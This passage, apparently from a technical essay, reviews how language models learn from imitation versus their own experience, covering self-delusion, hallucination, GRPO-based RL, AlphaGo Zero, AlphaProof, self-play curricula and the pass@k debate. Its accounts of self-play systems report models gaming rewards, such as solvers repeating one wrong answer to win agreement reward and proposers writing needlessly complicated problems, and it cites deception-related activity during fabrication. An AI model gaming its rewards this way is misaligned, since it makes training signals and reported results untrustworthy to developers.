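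Douglas and colleagues describe a related error, in which a model takes its own move as evidence about who is playing. In their card game, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, a quarter of all games are wins that began with a heart, and an eighth are wins with three diamonds. A model that has learned from these players and has to act like a winner therefore starts with a heart two times in three. If it started with a diamond, it would play two more and win, but it chooses its first move as though a less competent player were going to make the later ones.

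Retraining the model on its own winning games also removes this error. With each round, the share of games it starts with a diamond rises, from a third to a half, two-thirds and then four-fifths. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeating this retraining leads to an optimal policy in finite games, provided the model initially gives every action some chance.

### When the learner sees what the expert saw

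These remedies support training on a model's own actions, but they don't require the model to choose informative ones. Different recordings could also prevent the mistake. If they showed someone opening boxes without knowing where the prize was, half of the open boxes would contain frogs, and a model that only observed the recordings would correctly expect a prize half the time. This helps explain why Lampinen and colleagues could use imitation alone to teach a network to experiment, since their recordings included the results of the expert's experiments.

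The problem also disappears if the context reveals what the expert knew. If a label always marks the box that holds the prize, the model knows $\theta$ before it acts, so conditioning on its action and intervening on it give the same answer. A label that is right 90 per cent of the time still removes much of the error. The imitator follows the label in 90 per cent of games and goes against it in the rest, as the expert did. It finds the prize 82 per cent of the time but is always certain that it has chosen the right box, so its overconfidence falls from 50 percentage points to 18.

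### Text by people who knew more

Much of a language model's training text comes from people who knew things they didn't write down. A biographer looks up where someone was born and states it without describing the search. A model that has learned to write this way may name a town at random and continue as if it had looked it up. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper, guesses "Maxwell", and then treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell was the author.

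Leo Gao's post *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (2021) adds that an imitator asks for help only as often as its demonstrators did, even when it needs more help than they did. Someone who knows where a file is has no reason to ask, so the imitator doesn't ask either. It guesses, and acts as confidently as the demonstrator without telling the user that it is guessing. Gao expects larger models to have the same problem, and argues that RL discourages it because overconfident agents earn less reward.

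Ortega and colleagues proved that conditioning and intervening can give different predictions for text. We can still only guess how much of what chatbots invent comes from this difference, because neither Ortega's group nor Gao measured it and the Maxwell case is hypothetical.

A false answer can also be an ordinary guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues, proves that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the training data contained none. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that models know they are guessing, and cites research that found internal activity related to deception while a model was making something up. A model that guesses "Maxwell" can still represent the name as a guess, and it deludes itself only if the guess raises its own estimate that Maxwell wrote the paper.

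A fine-tuning experiment supports Gao's point about demonstrators who know too much. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) took 3,468 human-written answers, questioned a 4-billion-parameter base model about each claim in them, and removed the claims it couldn't recall. The model was then fine-tuned on the edited answers and asked for biographies of 500 people. Evidence supported 56.2 per cent of its claims, compared with 36.0 per cent after training on the original answers. Much of the difference came from the model declining to answer more often, 252 times instead of 4, and the number of supported claims fell by half. We would still expect this result if demonstrators who know no more than the learner teach it to admit ignorance.

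Becker and colleagues also replaced the human answers to factual questions with the base model's own unchecked answers. Support was then 34.0 per cent, slightly worse than with the human answers. Ortega and colleagues had warned that a model which relearns from its own text will only confirm its delusions. A model's own output helps when something outside the model, such as a padlock that stays shut, shows which parts were wrong.

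Fine-tuning can also make a model give false answers to questions it used to answer correctly. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that learning new facts lowered a model's accuracy on such questions by about 15 percentage points. They then taught it facts about invented things with either realistic names or random codes. Facts about things with realistic names did much more harm as their number grew, while a million facts about things with random codes did almost none. Both kinds should have done similar harm if the model were merely copying a habit of answering without knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. Such interference explains how a model loses knowledge, but not why it invents answers about things it never knew.

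### Building on earlier mistakes

Under self-delusion, a false statement in one answer should persist in the next. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 continue real conversations and found that earlier answers had harmed 104 of 729 new ones. In 27 cases the model repeated an earlier false fact or treated it as true, but more often it continued an old task or reused unsuitable code. When the researchers replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text, the problem disappeared in every case they retested from the three main categories. That was almost inevitable for false facts, because the unrelated text did not contain them. The earlier answers came from the original chat logs, not from GPT-5.2, so the study shows that a model relies on whatever appears in its own turns, regardless of who wrote it.

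Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced all but the last of a model's own answers in each conversation with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write the last one again. Across 2,973 conversations, scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also took a set of conversations that had gone badly and tried removing single earlier answers, about six per conversation. At least one removal improved the result in 63.7 per cent of these conversations, but most removals made no difference. A model's earlier answers can evidently mislead it, but they usually do little harm.

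Some of these effects look more like the card game than the boxes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, models kept a running total of numbers from a list they could see, and errors inserted into their earlier answers made them less accurate. Those errors could not mislead the models about any hidden fact. They could only suggest a careless writer, and the paper proposes that a model drifts towards "a personality that makes errors". Removing the earlier turns reduced the problem, while telling the model to check its work did not fully solve it. The reasoning models that escaped the problem did not look back at their earlier answers, which may be why they escaped it. RL may also have taught them to aim for correct answers instead of likely ones, but the study doesn't separate these explanations.

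Removing a mistake from the history is a poor remedy when the mistake has changed something outside the conversation. An agent that has deleted the wrong file needs to remember doing so. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the earlier tests had no environment in which a mistake could persist. Ortega and colleagues' solution keeps the action in the history and changes only what the model infers from it.

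### Recognising one's own words

To treat its own words as interventions, a model must first be able to tell them from other people's. G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models' predictions had three to four times lower entropy on their own output than on other text. When five models read one another's answers, each was most confident about its own. The effect was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. Olmo 3's training stages showed that base models lack the effect and that off-policy fine-tuning, which involves no self-generated experience, is enough to produce it.

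Part of the effect may need no concept of authorship. A model tends to become more confident after words to which it assigned high probability, and most of the words it writes are of this kind. When G. and Lindsey strengthened an internal signal of surprise in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, its entropy rose, meaning that its predictions became less certain. The same model could also report, when asked, that someone else had written the start of its answer. It used a separate mechanism for this, which compared the answer with a stored trace of what it had intended to write. This comparison is closer to what causal reasoning requires, although the prompts were simple.

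Neither ability shows that a model draws the right conclusions from its own words. In the game with the boxes, the entropy of the prize's location is 0.69 before the model picks and should stay the same afterwards, but for a deluded model it falls to zero. Self-delusion would therefore also lower entropy after a model's own output. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that models became more confident after seeing answers in their context, even when those answers were wrong, and that more than 75 per cent of their wrong choices repeated those wrong answers.

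A model's own actions sometimes justify greater confidence. Once a model has chosen to write about haggis, it can safely predict that the next sentence will be about haggis. But its choice of words should not make it more confident about a fact that those words cannot change. A direct test would have a model guess which of two boxes holds a prize and then give the probability that the guess is right. That probability should stay at one half after the model's own guess, and rise to one only if the guess came from someone who knew where the prize was.

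## Do reinforcement learning and self-play already supply self-selected experience?

Developers now train language models on millions of their own attempts at math and programming problems, with feedback on whether each attempt succeeded. *DeepSeek-V4* and the other recent systems described earlier all went through such training, so calling them passive learners overlooks much of how they were trained. Figures in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on an earlier reasoning model, show that the model learned from scores on about 5.3 million of its own answers in one run.

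Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a learner will eventually outgrow any fixed data, including text machine-generated by a fixed procedure. Data from the learner's own attempts stay useful, because a stronger learner gets further and meets new difficulties. They also think human judgement limits how good a learner can become, because a person rating an untried plan cannot credit a strategy whose merit they fail to see, whereas testing the result can reveal that merit. If they are right, pretraining only has to get a model to the point where it can start learning from its own attempts.

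### Sixteen attempts at every question

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RL to a pretrained model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A simple program then checked them against known answers or, for code, prepared test cases. The program also rewarded answers that followed a required layout, but it did not grade the reasoning.

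The GRPO method compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the answer's advantage. If four of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, the method limits the effect of any large shift in an answer's probability and penalises drift from a reference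 copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

After 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero solved 77.9 per cent of the problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition on a single try, up from 15.6 per cent. Its answers had become much longer. It had also begun to write "wait" and go back over earlier steps in its reasoning, though it may have learned this habit from its pretraining text.

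However, the answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make the finished R1, DeepSeek again used data from other sources, starting with thousands of demonstrations. For questions without a checkable answer, it trained one reward model on 66,000 pairs of better and worse answers and another on 106,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe.

### The same network, taught two ways

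The game of Go offers a cleaner comparison between learning from others and learning from oneself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, a program from 2017 that started with random moves and learned only by playing itself. Its neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, $p$, and an estimate of who will win, $v$. Before each move the program explores 1,600 possible continuations. At every branch it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

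$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the average result of the continuations that have tried the move in position $s$, $P$ is the probability that the network gave it, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for neglected moves. A move that the search has already tried nine times gets a tenth of the bonus of an untried move with the same probability. R1-Zero's training had no such bonus. It drew its 16 answers at random from the model's own distribution, however often the model had tried the same approach before.

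The search usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone. The network then learns from the search, by minimising

$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p$$

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here $z$ is the actual winner of the game, and $\pi$ gives the share of the search that went to each move. A better network makes the next search better, and so on.

Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on the moves of strong human players. It learned faster at first and remained better at predicting human moves, reaching about 60 per cent accuracy, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100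 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but had started from human games and used some hand-designed features.

This is strong evidence that a good imitator can be a mediocre player, but weaker evidence that a learner has to play the games itself, because the two networks differed in more than the source of their games. The human record showed only the move a person chose, while the search gave the self-taught network a weight for every move. The self-taught network also kept getting new games from ever stronger players. Training a fresh network on AlphaGo Zero's stored games and comparing it with the original would isolate the benefit of playing. Silver and colleagues did train fresh networks on such a store, but only to compare network designs.

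Go also suits self-play unusually well. AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it the exact rules, so it could simulate any line of play and score the outcome without error. Every game starts from the same empty board, and the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. Through self-play, the program learned in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about ladders, captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

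### A hundred million proofs

Mathematics has no single starting position, as a board game does, from which every problem can be reached. Google DeepMind faced this difficulty with AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that they pretrained a network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 single steps from human proofs. Silver and Sutton say that humans contributed around 100,000 formal proofs and AlphaProof generated a hundred million more.

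A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical prose into some 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. A bad translation did little harm, because the system could still practice by disproving a false statement. Lean checked each attempt, and the network learned from the successful ones. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. A separate program solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal.

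For the hardest problems, AlphaProof used a language model to write variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on them with RL before trying the original again. On past olympiad problems, 12 processor-hours of ordinary search solved 43.7 per cent, and 500 processor-days of this training solved 58.3 per cent. The training used a thousand times as much computation, so it was not necessarily more efficient. But training on machine-written variants did solve problems that a long search had not.

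### Problems at the edge of ability

AlphaProof's variants helped partly because practice on a problem that is far too hard teaches nothing. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem and makes eight attempts. The chance that all eight fail is $0.98^8$, or about 85 per cent. Every answer then earns the same reward as the average, every advantage is zero, and the group of answers leaves the model unchanged. A problem that the model solves 98 per cent of the time is just as wasteful, because 85 per cent of its groups contain no failure. In general, a group of $n$ attempts with success rate $p$ contains both successes and failures with probability

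$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts, this is 15 per cent when the success rate is 2 per cent, 57 per cent when it is 10 per cent, and 99 per cent when it is 50 per cent. Making 16 attempts, as R1-Zero did, raises the figure for a 2 per cent success rate to only 28 per cent.

Developers can avoid much of this waste by testing problems on the model and keeping those it solves some of the time. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a question if between three and seven of the model's ten answers agree, a range in line with earlier work. Different questions pass this test as the model improves, so what it studies next depends on its own performance, even though people wrote the rule.

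This filter resembles uncertainty sampling, which did badly with image classifiers. It is more likely to work when answers can be checked reliably, because it can then count actual successes instead of relying on the model's own estimate of difficulty. If the model sometimes solves a problem, other than by luck, that problem is within its reach.

But a filter can only pick from problems that someone has written. R1-Zero went through its questions about 1.6 times, which implies that it had roughly 208,000 of them. As a model improves, more of its problems become too easy, and somebody has to find harder ones.

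### Letting the model set the problems

Several groups have therefore given that job to the model. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) have a single model write and solve programming puzzles. As proposer, the model writes a short program and an input. Python runs the program twice, and the system discards the puzzle if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different results. As solver, the model must work out the output, find an input that gives a known output, or reconstruct the program from examples.

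The proposer earns nothing for a puzzle that the solver always or never solves. Otherwise it earns one minus the solver's success rate. This may seem to favour puzzles that are barely possible, but those usually end without a success and so earn nothing. If the solver makes $n$ attempts and succeeds with probability $p$, the proposer's expected reward is

$$1 - p - (1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts, it is highest when the solver succeeds about 26 per cent of the time.

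A coding model with 7 billion parameters, starting from one trivial program that returned its input, raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human problems scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although the puzzles were all about code. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. However, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained less from its own puzzles (3.2 points) than from a human collection (4.5). The "zero" in the title refers only to the RL stage, since all these models had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text and code.

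R-Zero does without Python. It starts with two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. If a share $\hat p$ of the answers match it, the Challenger earns

$$1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|$$

which is highest when exactly half of them do. It loses some of this reward if its question resembles others in the same batch. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters improved its average on mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.9, close to the 50.6 that it reached by practising on problems with human labels.

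Huang and colleagues also left the Challenger untrained to measure how much of this gain came from the choice of questions. Its questions raised the score to 45.0, so training it to find the right difficulty accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. With an 8-billion-parameter model, that training accounted for only a third of the gain, 1.6 points out of 5.1, and the rest came from practice on the untrained Challenger's questions.

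In games, the opponent determines how hard the game is. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model by having it play noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a negotiation game against itself. Its average on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. Fine-tuning the same model on 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the average to only 39.7, a result similar to AlphaGo Zero's. Self-play on poker alone raised it to 43.4. Since simple poker contains hardly any of the mathematics in those tests, training on it may have strengthened ways of reasoning that the model already had.

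Newer systems extend the idea beyond puzzles and games. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a proposer writes questions that take several searches to answer, and a solver learns to use a search engine by answering them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes Agent0, in which one agent sets tasks for another that can use software tools. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to a challenger and a solver.

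### How self-set problems go wrong

R-Zero's gains did not last. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three rounds and lost about 2.5 points in the fourth, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first. This is probably because the answers the Solver learned from became less reliable. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o check samples of these answers, 79 per cent were right in the first round and 63 per cent in the third. As the questions got harder, the Solver more often repeated the same mistake across its attempts, which a majority vote cannot catch.

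Self-play can fail even with a reliable check on the answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested a system like Absolute Zero with and without the filter that rejects faulty programs. The solver had to predict what a program would print. Training with the filter raised its accuracy from 14 per cent to between 67 and 71 per cent. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1 per cent under every reward they tried, including one that marked answers against Python's real output.

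The collapse happened in two ways. When the reward came from Python, the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output varied from run to run, so even accurate marking carried little information. When the reward came from agreement among the solver's answers, the solver could get full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language with no ambiguous outputs. Solvers that learned from the true output stayed near their starting accuracy of 53 per cent without a filter, but those that learned from agreement fell to 38 and 18 per cent.

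In runs that rewarded agreement, admitting 5 per cent of the faulty programs widened the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the test problems held up until a much larger share was admitted. The proposer's reward may have made matters worse, because the formula Pu and colleagues give lacks Absolute Zero's rule that impossible tasks earn nothing. A program with a random output could therefore earn the proposer nearly the full reward. The experiments still show that the choice of what to practise on can matter more than how the answers are marked. R-Zero's results support this, since the average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7 when Huang and colleagues removed its filter.

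Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found that over long runs a problem-writing model drifts towards valid but artificially complicated problems, which earn it reward without helping the solver. They had the model also score each problem for how natural it was and how relevant it was to a list of unsolved theorems. After 200 rounds, a solver with 7 billion parameters had proved more of these theorems in Lean than a model with 671 billion parameters did in four tries at each. This is the most encouraging result of the group, because the gains continued for much longer than in earlier systems. But the model did not choose the theorems used to guide its problem-writing.

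Without such a target, self-set problems tend to become monotonous. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that R-Zero's proposer stagnates early in training, at about the time the solver stops improving, and suggests that language differs from games in this respect. In Go, a stronger opponent forces a player to find new moves, whereas a proposer can keep earning its reward with one kind of question as long as the solver remains uncertain of the answer. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that such repetition escapes notice because the questions in a batch may differ in wording but exercise the same skill, and because types of question that disappear in one round return in a later one.

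Outside mathematics and code, the difficulty of a task is hard to measure, because a success rate means little when no program can mark the work, as with an essay. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that in such areas a proposer will favour tidy tasks like those in its pretraining text and neglect rarer, more demanding ones, such as interpreting a subtle metaphor. The model's choices then return it to the kind of material it was first trained on. A child's choices are less likely to confine her to what she already knows, because objects and people can respond in ways she didn't expect, as when she drops a cup or puzzles a parent.

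### What each system chooses

The table compares these learners with a child on the four choices that usually come together in her play.

| Learner | What comes next | Fit to present ability | Intervention | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Often chooses, within what adults provide | Her attention shifts as she learns | Handles objects and questions people | Often invents her own |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Chooses its answers; people supply the questions | Little, with a fixed set of questions | Submits answers and gets marks | People set it |
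| AlphaGo Zero | Its moves determine the positions | Its opponent improves with it | Any legal move, on a simulated board | People set it: win |
| AlphaProof | Chooses proof steps; people supply the original problems | Software adjusts effort; a language model writes variants of hard problems | Any proof step, in Lean | People set it: prove or disprove |
| Absolute Zero | Writes its own puzzles, of three fixed types | Reward depends on the solver's success | Its programs run in Python | People set the types and rewards |
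| R-Zero | Writes its own mathematics questions | Reward depends on the Solver's agreement | None outside the two models | People set the subject and rewards |
| SPIRAL | Its moves determine the positions | Its opponent improves with it | Any legal move, in three games | People set it: win |

All the machines in the table learn from data that depend on what they do, and most adjust the difficulty as they improve, some more systematically than a toddler does. So for the first two choices, a machine can already have much of what a child has, at least where a program can score the results.

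Reinforcement learning and self-play allow real interventions, but only narrow ones. AlphaGo Zero can try any legal move and observe the result, which someone who only watches recorded games cannot do. But the result is always another board position under rules the designers specified. The only information R1-Zero gets about the world is whether its answer to a question was right. A child who drops a spoon to annoy her father may discover that the dog likes porridge. A training environment with one reward and a fixed set of outcomes leaves little room for that kind of discovery, and the reward would not count it if it happened.

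None of the machines sets its own overall goal. Absolute Zero comes closest, since nobody tells it which puzzle to write, but every puzzle serves the goal set by its reward. The child with the velociraptor trap had a goal that no adult had given her or would have scored. The experiments with children didn't test the value of such goals, so we don't know how much a machine loses by not having them.

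## Does reinforcement learning discover anything that pretraining did not contain?

AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely through RL. A language model has already trained on trillions of tokens when RL begins, so a higher score afterwards is harder to interpret. The model may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may only have become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. If RL only sharpens, a model that practices on its own answers gets better at using its knowledge but does not add to it.

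### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers try to tell these possibilities apart by letting a model attempt each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 1 per cent of attempts has about a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

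Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first 10 per cent of the time and the second 1 per cent. Its average pass@1 is 5.5 per cent and its average pass@256 is about 96 per cent. RL then raises the success rate to 90 per cent on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Pass@1 rises to 45 per cent, but pass@256 falls to 50 per cent because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

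Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion to RL-trained versions of the same models, on six sets of mathematics problems. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Tests of programming and of reasoning about pictures gave similar results.

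The table follows a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through RL, tested on 821 competition problems that it did not train on.

| RL steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an RL-trained model solved 19 at least once, and its base model solved the same 19 and four more.

With many attempts, a weak model could get some answers right by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the correct answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. Guessing evidently doesn't explain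 the results, although the AIME check covers very few problems.

Yue and colleagues also claim that all the reasoning of the RL models already exists in the base models, but their evidence for this is weaker. They measured how probable the RL model's answers were under the base model, but only for two problems. When they compared six RL algorithms on the 821 problems, three scored a fraction of a point above the base model at 256 attempts. The table also shows that most of the decline came after step 150.

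### Does longer training help?

Researchers at NVIDIA argued that RL can extend a model's abilities if it runs for long enough. Their method, ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning"), includes several measures to keep the model exploring. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter models with up to thousands of attempts per question. Four of the ProRL researchers took part in the study.

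The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model had never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of these changes must be luck, since a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may not solve it in another run, but luck alone would not produce nearly four times as many losses as gains. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12 to 96 per cent, yet the starting model and the trained model both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. RL did extend what the model could solve on three other kinds of puzzle, where the first ProRL model kept its advantage however many attempts the researchers allowed.

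The comparison understates what RL can contribute, because ProRL's starting model had already learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with RL. Some of the starting model's ability may therefore come from DeepSeek-R1's RL training rather than from pretraining.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model can gain new abilities even as its pass@256 falls, because larger losses can outweigh the gains. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 12.5 per cent, which implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 100 per cent. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but may reduce the variety of the model's solutions. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems,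 average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, by lowering the probability of the wrong answers, raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A refined version of this method raised it from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent on AIME 2025, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the refined method solved three more than the base model and GRPO solved two fewer. On three other benchmarks, the refined method matched the base model or beat it by less than half a point. These results show that much of the loss in pass@256 is avoidable, but they are weak evidence of new ability.

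The same results can support different conclusions. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a 1-billion-parameter model through RL on school arithmetic. Pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent and pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9. They see this as sharpening, because the model could solve nearly all the problems before RL. By Yue and colleagues' standard, the rise in pass@256 is a small extension.

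### Problems the starting model never solves

On ordinary benchmarks, nobody knows how many similar problems a model's pretraining data contained. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, avoided this difficulty by inventing a programming language based on Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured symbols they carry. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each.

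Ordinary RL failed as well, since a model learns nothing from problems it always gets wrong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) calls for some external structure to get past this point. Sun and colleagues supplied it by first giving partial credit for each test case a program passed. After about 100 steps, they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For another 450 steps, the model solved less than 1 per cent of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply, and it eventually solved the whole family of puzzles.

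This is the clearest case of RL teaching a language model to do something it could not do before. But the training relied on partial credit that people designed, and the trained models still did badly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled the pretraining too. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems with two to ten arithmetic operations, then applied RL at several levels of difficulty. On problems with up to ten operations, RL improved pass@1 but not pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by as much as 42 per cent, provided the RL problems were slightly too hard for the model, with 11 to 14 operations. A solution counted only if every step was right, so lucky guesses at the final answer did not count.

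The model also needed enough exposure to a problem's setting during pretraining. RL could not transfer the model's skills to a setting that appeared in none of the pretraining problems, or in only 0.1 per cent of them. One per cent was enough, even though those examples were all very simple.

This helps to reconcile the two camps. Mathematics benchmarks resemble much of what models read in pretraining, so RL has less to add there than on artificial puzzles. The findings still conflict on whether RL can teach a model to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that RL extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the model had first seen worked two-part examples. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem required both. But in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*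 (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained with RL on a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic could build expressions with structures they had not met in training.

The line between sharpening and discovery may also be less clear than the dispute suggests. If a solution has 30 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the solution about once in a billion attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 90 per cent, the model will complete it about once in 24 attempts. RL has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem it would practically never have solved before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument, that RL builds new and complex lines of reasoning by improving the simpler tasks within them.

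### How much the base model must already know

Strictly speaking, a language model "contains" every possible proof, because it gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small. What matters is how many attempts it would need. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this with a coverage coefficient:

$$C = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

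Here $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\pi^*$ is the best policy that RL could reach. If $\pi^*$ assigns a proof a probability of one half and the base model assigns it one in 2,000, $C$ is at least 1,000. $C$ is roughly the number of answers that must be sampled from the base model to get a good one.

For a simple class of models, Foster and colleagues proved that any algorithm that finds its answers by sampling from the model needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of

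$$\min\left\{C,\; e^{R/\beta}\right\}$$

samples. $R$ is the largest possible reward, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the base model. A heavy penalty keeps $\pi^*$ close to the base model, which is why the second term can be the smaller one.

Choosing what to try does reduce the number of answers that someone has to check. Common RL methods rely on good answers appearing by chance, so this number can also grow with $C$. With an algorithm that deliberately seeks informative answers, it grows only with the complexity of the problem and the accuracy required. The model must still generate many candidates, just as an active learner may have to look through many unlabelled examples.

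Foster and colleagues also show that exploring in stages can help, under further assumptions. If a model gives each token of a particular 1,000-token proof a probability of 90 per cent, it will write that proof about once in $10^{46}$ attempts. But if the learner can tell which partial proofs are worth continuing, it only has to find one likely token at a time. The partial credit in the Manufactoria experiment worked similarly, by rewarding progress that the model could already make.

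A base model gets its coverage from pretraining. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define it for a model $\hat\pi$ and the distribution $\pi_{\mathcal{D}}$ that produced its training text:

$$\text{Cov}_N = P\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathcal{D}}(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

Coverage can be measured by the share of the source's answers that the model produces at least $N$ times less often than the source does, so a lower value is better. Training a model to predict the next token provably improves coverage, and can do so before the model's overall predictions of long texts become accurate. In experiments with a graph puzzle, coverage predicted success over many attempts better than the usual measure of fit did. But the theory assumes that the training text includes good answers to the task with reasonable probability. A fixed corpus therefore largely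 determines which problems the model can start to practise on.

### Losing variety, and paying for it

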